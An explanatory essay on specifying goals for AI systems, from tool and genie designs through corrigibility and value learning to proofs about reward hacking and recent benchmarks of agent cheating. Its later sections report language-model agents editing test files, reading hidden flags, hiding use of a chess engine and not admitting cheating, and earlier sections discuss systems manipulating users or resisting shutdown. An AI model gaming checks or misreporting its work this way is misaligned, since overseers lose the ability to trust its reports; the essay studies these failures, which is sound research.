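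Outside evaluators may be able to measure even less. Fable 5's classifiers kept them from measuring the underlying model in the blocked subjects, and Mythos 5 was not publicly available. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days and the foundation wanted to keep its questions private. Anthropic can also retune the classifiers at any time, so a limit testers found in June might not have held in September.

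Developers can sometimes establish a system's limits from how they built it, without testing for them. AlphaFold produces only protein structures, so it cannot write a threatening letter. A hospital could get a similar guarantee from a general model by running it behind software that accepts only X-rays and returns only "refer" or "do not refer". The model might still misread an X-ray, but nobody could use it to get instructions for a weapon. The hospital would also give up nearly everything else the model can do.

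## The range of goals, from a single task to human values

A hospital that lets a model answer only "refer" or "do not refer" has limited what the system can output. A designer can also leave the system free to act but limit the goal it pursues. To compare the many kinds of goal that alignment researchers have proposed, suppose a health minister asks an AI system to reduce deaths from malaria in her country. The table lists ways of handling this request, from the most limited to the most open-ended.

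| Kind of goal | What the designer must write down | What the system decides | When the work is finished | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or oracle (answers questions) | The question, the data and a way to score answers | Which plan scores best and how to explain it | When the answer is on the screen | A bad policy, if the minister acts on the answer |
| AI services | A separate job for each service, with a budget and a deadline | How to do each job | When each job is complete | One bad forecast or late delivery, if staff notice it |
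| Task-directed system, or genie | One finite task and the side effects to avoid | How to plan and carry out the whole task | When every household has a bed net | Harm along the way, such as a toxic insecticide in people's homes |
| Instruction-following | Whose instructions count and how to treat them | What each instruction means | When the current instruction is complete, though the duty to obey continues | A misread order, plus whatever happens before the minister corrects it |
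| Doing what the user means | How to infer intentions and when to check them | The requirements that the minister never mentioned | When the minister would call the job done | A wrong guess that nobody checks |
| Narrow value learning | How to learn preferences about a particular job | What the minister would want at each step | When the job ends | A programme that departs from her wishes until she notices |
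| Assistance game (the system is unsure of the goal) | The possible goals and how people's behaviour reveals them | Which goal is right and when to ask | When nothing more would help, which may be never | Confident pursuit of the wrong goal |
| Ambitious value learning | How to learn what people value in the long run | Most things, including how much malaria matters | Never | A lasting mistake about what people value |
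| Sovereign (acts on idealised human values) | Whose values count, and how to idealise and combine them | Everything else | Never | Possibly the whole future, if nobody can correct it |

The categories overlap, since a system that follows instructions also has to work out what they mean. But the further down the table a goal is, the less the designer specifies about malaria and the more about people, including whose judgement counts and how the system should interpret it.

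### Tools that compute and display

Karnofsky's proposal for software that works like Google Maps depends on separating the step that calculates the best action from the step that carries it out. In his argument, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces at length, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool shows the user A, its probable results and other actions that score well. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these steps in most modern software and leave out the one that acts.

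For the minister, P might be the number of deaths prevented next year, D the country's health records and A a plan for spending the budget. If the tool needed more data, it would explain why and suggest how to collect them. Neither of the tool's two steps involves getting its plan adopted, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery. He contrasted this with the usual idea of an oracle, which he thought other writers treated as a confined agent with its own goals. He also expected a tool to be useful enough to help researchers design a safe agent.

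In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) objected that this description leaves out the hard parts. The program has to understand what the user wants, predict the effects of actions, find a good plan among far too many to check, and explain it. Even with an explanation, people may be unable to judge the plan. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will supposedly cure cancer, people cannot work out how the protein will fold. AlphaFold could now help with the folding, but the user would then rely on a second system whose reasoning they can't follow.

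A designer might fix this by also scoring the tool on how accurately the user understands its predictions. Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example of how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone, the cost is zero and the prediction was accurate. Scoring the tool only on results would remove the reason to be accurate, since a false prediction might lead the user to a better outcome.

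Part of this problem comes from rewarding advice for what happens after the user hears it. If the user accepts the advice with probability p, its expected result is

p × (result if accepted) + (1 − p) × (result if rejected)

Suppose plan A would prevent 1,000 deaths but the minister has only a 20% chance of accepting it, while plan B would prevent 600 and has a 90% chance. If a rejected plan prevents no deaths, A would prevent 200 deaths in expectation and B 540. A system scored this way recommends B, and it can raise its score further by exaggerating B's benefits to make the minister more likely to accept. Drexler suggests scoring advice only on the result it would have if the user accepted it. The system then compares 1,000 with 600, recommends A and gains nothing by persuading the minister.

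This is a good answer to the worry about manipulation, but it doesn't make the estimate of 1,000 deaths more reliable. Drexler warns that companies competing for customers may still build advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Even a safe tool may lose customers to an agent. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, points out that people want to be at their destination more than they want directions. Waiting for human approval also limits how much a faster system can help. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. In chess matches between teams that combined people and computers, the people at first helped greatly by choosing among the moves the software suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of their human members' mistakes.

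Programmers also turn tools into agents without competition. A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* described routinely letting a program act on its answers, with as little human input as possible, once it answers a question reliably. Yudkowsky's examples include car software that changes the fuel mixture without asking the driver.

Gwern also argues that being able to act makes a system better at answering questions. A tool with a fixed set of health records has to rely on whatever clinics happened to report to estimate where malaria is spreading. An agent can send testing teams to the districts it is least sure about, and learn more from the same number of tests. Choosing data, deciding how long to work on a problem and looking things up are all actions. An agent can also just answer questions, so Gwern concludes that the best agent must be at least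 as good as the best tool, as long as it can learn when other actions don't help.

Karnofsky had allowed for some of this. He would let a tool collect data through a fixed list of safe actions, and would drop human review of particular steps once they had proved reliable. But each review he dropped would make the tool more like an agent, and he didn't say where to stop.

Gwern was largely right about the market, since companies now sell general models as agents. The argument from speed is weaker for decisions that are not urgent. A trading firm can lose money by waiting a second for approval, but a minister loses little by taking a week to choose next year's malaria programme. Drexler expects people to keep control of long-term strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people have time to choose among them.

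### Dividing the work into services

Drexler would divide the minister's request among many AI services. One might forecast outbreaks, another design drug trials and another schedule bed net deliveries. Engineers already limit a typical system's purpose, actions, resources and side effects. The minister and her staff would keep the broad aim of reducing deaths.

Drexler applies this to alignment researcher Nate Soares's example of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer and steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one job for one system. The work consists of very different tasks, and laws already require people to oversee experiments on patients. AI could help these overseers by predicting which parts of a plan people would object to. He concludes that automating medical research does not require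 anyone to define human welfare.

Bostrom argued that many different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Drexler accepts this for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but not for a service that only has to translate one sentence, because acquiring more computers would waste time. But he recalls an observation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a narrow goal can still lead to an enormous one. A system told to play the best possible game of chess could use every available resource to build chess-playing machinery. Limits on a goal therefore have to cover the effort spent on it as well as its subject.

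Someone also has to decide which jobs the services do next. Drexler treats much of this coordination as further limited jobs, such as consulting users and monitoring quality. That works as long as the minister's staff choose the jobs. If they set up a system to keep commissioning whatever jobs reduce deaths, the services together will pursue an open-ended goal, even though each still has a finite job.

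### Giving one system a whole task

A genie plans and carries out a whole task itself. Yudkowsky lists some of what its designer would have to convey if it were asked to paint all cars pink. The goal must concern actual cars, not the pink pixels in a webcam image. The system must not use poisonous paint to save money, run over bystanders, or paint everything in sight to make sure it includes every car. It should also ask before it develops new technology or takes control of more resources.

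For malaria, the task might be to give every household in one district an insecticide-treated bed net by June. The designer would need to specify that a net in a locked warehouse doesn't count, and that nobody may rob one household to supply another or force people to accept nets. Yudkowsky suggests having the system stay close to the examples it has seen. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a category and 4, 14 and 28 are not, "all odd numbers" fits, but so does the more cautious "all odd numbers between 3 and 19". A cautious system would distribute nets much as earlier campaigns did, and would ask about anything unusual.

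Stopping the task safely can take more than switching off the computer. In Yudkowsky's example, the system has built tiny machines to do the painting, so an abort button must stop them too. The malaria equivalent might be genetically modified mosquitoes that, once released, would keep breeding after the system was off. Researchers have proposed penalties for large side effects and ways to make a system stop at "good enough", but both have problems.

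A genie's main advantage is that its users can answer questions before and during each task. On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests that building one instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". People could then use limited tasks to get through the most dangerous period of AI development and decide later what to do with the long-term future.

This order of difficulty may be wrong. "Deliver the nets without doing anything terrible" depends on everything people consider terrible, so the finite task may contain much of the larger problem. A machine might even learn the general idea of what a person wants more easily than a long list of things to avoid. In his Arbital comments, Yudkowsky put the chance that a sovereign is much harder to build than a cautious genie at more than 50%, which leaves considerable room for doubt.

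A genie also tempts its users to misuse their position every time they give an order, whereas the makers of a sovereign would face that temptation mainly while building it. The minister could ask a genie to reduce malaria deaths only in districts that vote for her party, and a perfectly obedient one would comply.

### Following instructions and accepting correction

A genie receives a new goal with each order. An instruction-following system would have one standing goal, to do what certain people tell it. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd compares such a system to a good employee. This employee, when told to increase sales of one product, does not take customers from another of the company's products. They also ask before arranging a holiday for the boss, even if they are sure the boss needs one. An AI working for the minister would likewise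 ask before committing her whole budget to one contract, because doing so would limit what she could tell it to do next.

The designer now has to specify whose instructions count, instead of describing a good malaria programme. The system needs rules for what to do if the minister contradicts her deputy or leaves office, or if an order comes from a stolen account. It also needs a rule for applying old instructions in new circumstances.

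Herd wants the goal to include past, present and future instructions, so that the system does not pursue its latest order obsessively. But a powerful system could seize control of the country to ensure it could carry out later orders. Obeying an order to shut down would also prevent it from following future instructions. Herd hopes that people can deal with such conflicts by questioning the system and giving it background instructions while it is still fairly weak. The plan depends on the system's abilities growing over months or years. If they grew much faster, Herd accepts that it might not work.

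Much of the appeal of this approach comes from corrigibility, a disposition to let the people in charge correct, change or shut down the system. The designer of a corrigible system does not have to get the goal right the first time. This would address Karnofsky's complaint about plans for superhuman AI that leave no opportunity to correct mistakes. It also makes a corrigible system with limited tasks an attractive first step for people who do not yet know how to specify human values.

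Researchers have not settled on an exact definition of corrigibility. Herd distinguishes Yudkowsky's original sense, which includes stopping on command, from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's broader and looser sense, in which the system also helps people understand it and fix its mistakes. Herd thinks instruction-following has all the advantages of Yudkowsky's sense and some of the advantages of Christiano's.

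Even the first sense is hard to define. A system could always obey the off switch but write its reports so that the minister never wants to use it. She would have lost control, even though the system accepts every correction she makes. A designer can't forbid the system to influence her, because every useful report does that. The definition has to separate informing her from manipulating her, and one natural test is what she would accept if she understood everything. But that test depends on her deeper values, which corrigibility was supposed to let designers deal with later.

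This is a strong objection to writing corrigibility as a formula. It matters less if developers train systems on examples, because people can often recognise manipulation without being able to define it. The system's behaviour could still be uncertain in cases that people find unclear.

### Doing what the user means

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks systems by how much of a user's intention they can work out. At the bottom, the system understands nothing beyond the task, so a minister who asks it to prevent malaria has to veto a plan to move everyone out of their villages. One level up, it has a rough model of what people care about and proposes fewer plans of this kind. At the next level, it predicts both the outcome of a plan and what she expects that outcome to be, and reports any difference.

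At the next level up, the system has a psychological model of the minister and can guess why she wants fewer deaths. A still more advanced system can notice that learning some further fact might change her mind. Unless people have very good reason to trust its model, Yudkowsky recommends that it warn her about the fact rather than act on what it thinks she would decide. The top level is extrapolated volition, which replaces her actual wishes with those she would have if she were as intelligent as the system.

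Each step up the hierarchy saves the user work but depends on a more complicated model of what she wants. Yudkowsky lists the risk that people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. If a ministry makes 10,000 requests a year, a system that interprets 99% of them correctly will get 100 wrong, and the staff may no longer be checking. At 99.999999%, his example of a safer level, the ministry could expect one mistake in 10,000 years. Another risk is that a system that makes its own plans from a model of human wishes has a very complicated goal, which is harder to train and more likely to break. Yudkowsky thinks this may be less likely if the model only flags problems in plans that come from another source.

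### Learning from what people want

In value learning, a system works out people's preferences from evidence such as their choices and comments. Narrow value learning covers the preferences needed for a particular kind of work. The system might learn that the minister prefers local suppliers and wants rural clinics to receive drugs first. Ambitious value learning aims to learn what people value in the long run well enough to guide almost any decision. Such a system could decide that the minister should spend less on malaria and more on schools.

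In an exchange on Arbital, Christiano argued that a genie could consult a person on only a small share of its decisions, and for the rest predict the person's answer and act on it. Asking about every medium-term decision would soon become impractical, especially if the person needed help from other AI systems to answer.

Christiano also thought most mistakes in these predictions would be ordinary. The system might choose a supplier the minister dislikes, but it would need very little understanding to predict that she would not order her own death. He claimed that the predicting system could fail catastrophically only if it made a wrong prediction or if the original genie would also have failed.

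Yudkowsky (2015) replied that this is true only "so long as nothing goes wrong". If the system predicts the minister's answers to 99 questions and then asks her the hundredth, she has not seen the earlier 99 and may approve a step she would have rejected had she followed the whole plan. The system might also find ways to get her approval that the original genie would not have found. Yudkowsky thought it would be much easier to teach a cautious system to make a burrito without large side effects than to have it predict everything people would think about the consequences.

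They disagreed partly about which mistakes matter. Christiano's argument is persuasive for occasional errors in routine decisions, since someone can notice an unwanted supplier and change it. It is weaker if the system searches thousands of plans for the one with the highest predicted approval. That search is likely to find plans that the system wrongly predicts people will like, including strange plans that nobody has ever given an opinion on.

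### Keeping the system unsure of the goal

A designer can also make the system treat its goal as unknown. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed this approach, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in 2016. AISafety.info's *What is "Do what I mean"?* describes it as hiding the goal from the AI. In their game, now often called an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine learns about the reward from what the person does and says.

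Uncertainty can make asking a question worthwhile. Suppose the system is considering a new insecticide that also harms fish. Spraying is worth 10 points if the minister accepts that harm and −30 if she doesn't. Bed nets are worth 4 points either way, and asking her subtracts 1 point because of the delay. The system assigns an 80% probability to her accepting the harm.

| Choice | At 80% confidence | At 99% confidence |
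|---|---|---|
| Spray without asking | 2 | 9.6 |
| Distribute nets without asking | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then do what she prefers | 7.8 | 8.94 |

At 80% confidence, asking is the best choice, even though no rule requires the system to consult her. At 99%, the system sprays without asking. This is reasonable if the confidence is justified, but the same calculation would also make a wrongly confident system act without asking.

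An assistance game can have a narrow scope, such as one malaria campaign, or cover everything a person values. The designer must supply a set of possible goals and a theory of how people's behaviour reflects them, but does not have to state which goal is right. If the minister rejects spraying because an election is coming, and the theory assumes that she always acts for public health, the system will learn that spraying is bad for public health. More examples of the same behaviour would make it more confident in this mistake.

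### Acting on idealised values

Coherent extrapolated volition is the most open-ended of these goals. Arbital defines it as what a person, or everyone, would have told the system to do if they were as intelligent as the system. They would then know more, be able to consider more arguments and reflect better on themselves. A sovereign would act on its estimate of these wishes without waiting for orders.

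The minister's request would then be only one piece of evidence. The system might conclude that better-informed people would wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, or spend the money on clean water first. It might do neither if it found that they would rather solve the problem slowly themselves.

The designer doesn't have to write anything about nets, insecticide or even malaria, but does have to decide whose wishes to include and which changes to those wishes count as improvements. A person who learned everything the system knows might change so much that the original person would reject their advice. Better-informed people might also still disagree, so the system would need a way to combine their wishes. The designer could check a list of households by visiting the district, or a prediction about the minister by asking her, but can't ask the idealised minister anything.

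Yudkowsky thinks sovereigns may be impossibly hard to build in practice, but he advises researchers to think about them first. This should give researchers a fuller list of problems, and they can then check whether a simpler design avoids each one. One such problem is deciding who counts as "everyone". The minister can send more nets to a village that was left out of a bed net campaign, but if a sovereign's designer leaves out a group of people, the system may have no reason to listen when they object.

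## Why a precise goal is hard to get right

Some precise goals are easy to write down. Bostrom's examples are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimal places of pi indefinitely. He observes that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like these than one with human-like values. A programmer can state the pi goal in a few lines of code because mathematicians have formulas for the digits, but nobody has a formula for justice or friendship.

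Goals that are easy to specify are rarely ones anyone wants a powerful system to pursue. Bostrom (2014) notes in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* that a superintelligence told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible is unlikely to be safe. Carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition might turn out well but is far beyond what anyone can code. The difficulty in Claim 2 is therefore to specify a goal that is both precise and right.

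Designers usually settle for a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the proxy in a way the designers did not want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite a program in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

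### Leaving something out

Suppose the health minister has 100 million dollars to divide between bed nets and clinics, and each extra million spent on either one does less good than the one before. If x million goes to nets and y million to clinics, let the total benefit be √x + √y. She starts with 10 million on nets and asks an AI system to maximise the benefit from nets, forgetting to mention clinics.

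| Nets (millions) | Clinics (millions) | Benefit from nets (the proxy) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At first the country gains, because nets were underfunded. Past the halfway point each transfer does more harm than good, and by the end the country is worse off than when the system started. The proxy rises throughout, so a minister who watched only that would think everything was going well.

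Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that this happens under fairly general conditions. In their model, a person values several features of the world and would always like more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the robot's score counts only some of these features. If the robot maximizes its score and the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. The person can end up arbitrarily badly off if an omitted feature can fall far enough. The minister's loss stops at 10 only because spending on clinics can't fall below zero.

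The theorem's main condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns or rising costs are roughly enough, and both are common. The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops optimising, so it doesn't rule out using an incomplete score for a while. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content recommendation service care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, but score only two of these. Total value can rise at first, but it eventually falls below its starting level whichever two they choose.

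One remedy is to have the robot leave every omitted feature exactly as it found it, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard when the list of omitted features is long and nobody has written it down. Another is to let people revise the score as they go. The minister could reward spending on nets until an extra million would do as much good in clinics, then stop the system at 50 million. This works only if the system moves slowly enough for her to react, avoids destroying clinics for no gain, and leaves her able to change the score.

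A score can also go wrong by including too much. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal, and after reaching the goal it spends a long time elsewhere before it can try again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and each round takes 1,000 steps, for an average of 0.1 points a step. If the designer mistakenly gives 5 points for every step in the intermediate state, the agent scores highest by staying there forever and never reaching the goal.

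### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues asked what it would take for a proxy to be completely safe. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its expected total under another. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy J₁ is hackable with respect to the designer's true goal J₂ if changing from some policy π to another policy π′ raises J₁ but lowers J₂. If no such pair of policies exists, the two functions are unhackable, and improving the proxy score cannot make the outcome worse.

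In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room it counts. A rough proxy that gives one point per room is also safe if the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

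Even the safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected score of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner on average. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, even though it is worth less to the owner.

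Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. Any proxy that simplifies the true goal without becoming trivial is therefore hackable. The theorem still holds if the set is limited to policies that score close to the best possible, or to policies with almost no randomness, because both sets still allow small, continuous changes in the probabilities of actions.

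If the robot has only a finite list of policies to choose from, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. You can find one by starting with the true reward and changing it gradually until it is about to reverse the ranking of two policies. At that point the two policies tie, so the proxy can't rank the worse one higher. The guarantee is modest, because the proxy may differ from the true reward only by ignoring one distinction between policies, and building it this way requires knowing the true reward.

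*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a guarantee that covers just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired proxy reward function. Designers can also limit how hard a system optimises, for example with quantilizers, which pick at random among the better ordinary actions instead of taking the best one.

The theorem counts against the idea that a designer can reward a narrow task and leave out human values. If those values are the true reward, the narrow reward is a proxy for them, so it is hackable. But the definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a policy that leaves the dishes dirty but solves climate change would make a dishwashing reward hackable, even though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to discover that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive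 and argues that a better one would count a case as hacking only if the true reward fell below some threshold.

A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment that used deliberately flawed proxies in nine settings, where optimising them caused reward hacking in five. The theorem shows that designers can't expect to prove safety from the proxy alone, but it doesn't show how often hacking will occur.

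### Tasks that rewards cannot express

All of this assumes that some reward function captures what the designer wants. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks, no Markov reward captures the goal. The paper's simplest example is a robot on a grid that has to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. A Markov reward can't express this because going left from a given square must earn the same reward whether the robot has been going left all along or has just turned.

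A smaller case shows why no choice of numbers can help. Suppose a robot must paint one of two rooms white and the other blue, and either room can be the white one. White earns a points in the first room and c in the second, while blue earns b in the first and d in the second.

| First room | Second room | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Blue | Yes | a + d |
| Blue | White | Yes | b + c |
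| White | White | No | a + c |
| Blue | Blue | No | b + d |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable plans therefore can't both have higher totals than both unacceptable plans. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this task, in which an agent with two possible actions must take a different one in each of two states.

The designer can fix the painting task by treating the colour of the first room as part of the current situation. This works when only a few facts about the past matter and the designer knows which ones. Keeping track of 20 yes-or-no facts would multiply the number of situations by about a million.

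Tasks with no suitable reward are not rare. When Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they found some in nearly every setting they tried. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies similar limits for tasks that involve several objectives, sensitivity to risk, or what an agent could do as well as what it does.

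Abel and colleagues found an efficient procedure that, given a complete description of a finite environment, either produces a suitable reward for a task or shows that none exists. The designer also has to know where the system will operate, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

### Goals written in logic

Linear temporal logic can express many goals that depend on a whole sequence of events. It combines statements about the world with operators such as "always" and "eventually", so a designer can directly write a goal like "eventually one room is white and the other is blue". But Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a system can't reliably learn to achieve many of these goals from a finite amount of experience.

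Imagine a robot in a room with two buttons. One opens the exit and the other locks it permanently, but the robot doesn't know which is which. On any press, a button works with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The robot can practise and start again as often as it likes, and its goal is to leave eventually. Once it has seen either button work, it knows what to do. Until then, it can only guess. The chance of seeing a button work in N practice presses is at most

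1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in a million, 10,000 presses give the robot only about a 1% chance of learning anything. To be 90% sure of learning the right choice, it needs at least 1,600 presses if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no fixed number of presses is always enough.

A deadline solves the problem. If the robot has only 100 presses in which to leave and p is one in a million, it will almost certainly fail with either button, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers its chance of success. Without a deadline, the robot is certain to leave eventually if it keeps pressing the right button and certain to be trapped if it keeps pressing the wrong one. Yang and colleagues prove that a learning system can guarantee near-best performance in every environment if, and only if, a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether the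 goal has been met. No fixed number is enough for "eventually leave" or "never lock the exit".

This limit is less severe than it sounds, because designers often know something about the environment. For example, if they know the smallest probability that matters, they can work out how much practice is enough. But "never cause a disaster" has exactly the form that the theorem rules out, and people know least about the probabilities of rare disasters.

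### Pointing at diamonds

A reward for painting rooms also assumes that the system can tell what a room is. The note *diamond maximizer* isolates this problem with the task of writing a program that, given practically unlimited computing power, would turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons. Nobody knows how to write this program, even though its goal seems clear and involves no human values.

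Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why it is hard to give an agent the goal of making diamonds. A natural starting point is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might explain its observations and favours those that predict them well. The designer knows how to read a program's predictions, such as the next image from a webcam. But the designer has no general rule for finding diamonds inside the program, because it could represent the world in any way. If the designer rewards images of diamonds instead, the agent can put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

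The designer could require the agent to describe the world as a collection of atoms, with every carbon atom labelled 6, which makes diamonds easy to count. But suppose the designer did this before anyone had discovered nuclear physics. When the agent's experiments reveal protons and neutrons, it has no way to represent them as part of the world. Its best explanation is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating everything it sees. It would try to make diamonds in the imagined world that contains the computer, and ignore the matter around it.

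A person would conclude that carbon atoms turned out to have parts. Nobody has found a formula that makes an agent revise its goal in this sensible way, and the revision can involve a choice. Once the agent knows about neutrons, for example, it has to decide whether the heavier carbon-14 counts as carbon. It could ask its programmers, but if it identifies them by their carbon atoms, it has the same problem finding them.

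Modern AI makes part of this problem easier. A language model has learned how people use the word "diamond", so a developer can refer to diamonds without describing atoms. The goal then depends on the model's concept of a diamond, and nobody can read the exact boundaries of that concept from the weights. Relying on the concept is probably good enough for sorting jewellery, but it is less reassuring when a system searches through every possible arrangement of matter for whatever fits the concept best.

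### The right score and the wrong goal

Even with a perfect scoring rule, training can produce a system with the wrong goal, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

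The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But in every training level, an agent trying to reach the right-hand end would have earned just as much. Abel and colleagues describe the same gap mathematically, noting that every reward function gives the same value to two policies that differ only in a situation that never arises. No improvement to the reward could have separated the two goals without different training levels.

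Developers can reduce the risk that a model learns the wrong goal by varying the training examples, if they know what to vary. Moving a coin around in a game is easy. It is harder to train an assistant on enough cases where pleasing the user and helping the user require different answers, especially when graders can't always tell whether an answer helps or only pleases.

Goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking affect the score differently. The agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, while the boat that circles for power-ups gets a very high one. But both look like a capable system doing the wrong thing, so a developer who sees only the behaviour may not know whether to change how the system is scored or the examples it is trained on.

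### How often current models cheat

Researchers have recently begun to measure reward hacking in language models that work as agents, which requires telling cheating from honest success. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) does this with programming tasks that no honest solution can pass, so any model that passes must have cheated. Leading models cheated frequently on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more.

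*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents solvable programming problems but made it easy to cheat by editing the test files or hard-coding the expected answers. It compared three ways of catching this: extra hidden tests, checks for edited files, and a language model acting as judge. The judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Most earlier tests covered a single kind of task, so *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds ways to cheat into a range of text-based games, where software can detect the cheating automatically.

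*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that use software tools. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents three machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, and two language models judged whether each improvement was genuine. Kouremetis (2026) reports in *Every Model Cheats* on 22 models that attempted 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. The security company Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Faisal (2026) gives the December results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

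| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| *BAITBENCH* | 20.8% (a Kimi model) | 76.1% (a Claude Opus model) |
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

These rates are not comparable across tests, since agents are more likely to cheat when a test includes a planted shortcut than on an ordinary task. Claude models have the lowest rates on one test and the highest on another, although the versions differ. A low rate can also reflect a lack of effort. When *BAITBENCH* counted only the runs in which the agent engaged with the task, the Kimi model's rate rose to 46.8%.

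In the hacking challenges, an agent proves that it has broken into a system by submitting a secret text called a flag. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the flag from the files that ran the test. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models also cheated on security tasks run by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

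Spelling out what counts as cheating can reduce it without eliminating it. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still had passes that involved cheating, four cheated more when told not to, and agents shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own files. An explicit rule helped less in *BAITBENCH*, where the overall rate fell from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while most of the others changed little.

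Some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never mentioned this in its final report. After Hoang added a definition saying that the test was about what the model could work out for itself, Astra did not use the engine in any of five further attempts. A person could reasonably have read the original wording as either allowing or forbidding an engine, so the goal was partly at fault, though this ambiguity does less to excuse the missing disclosure.

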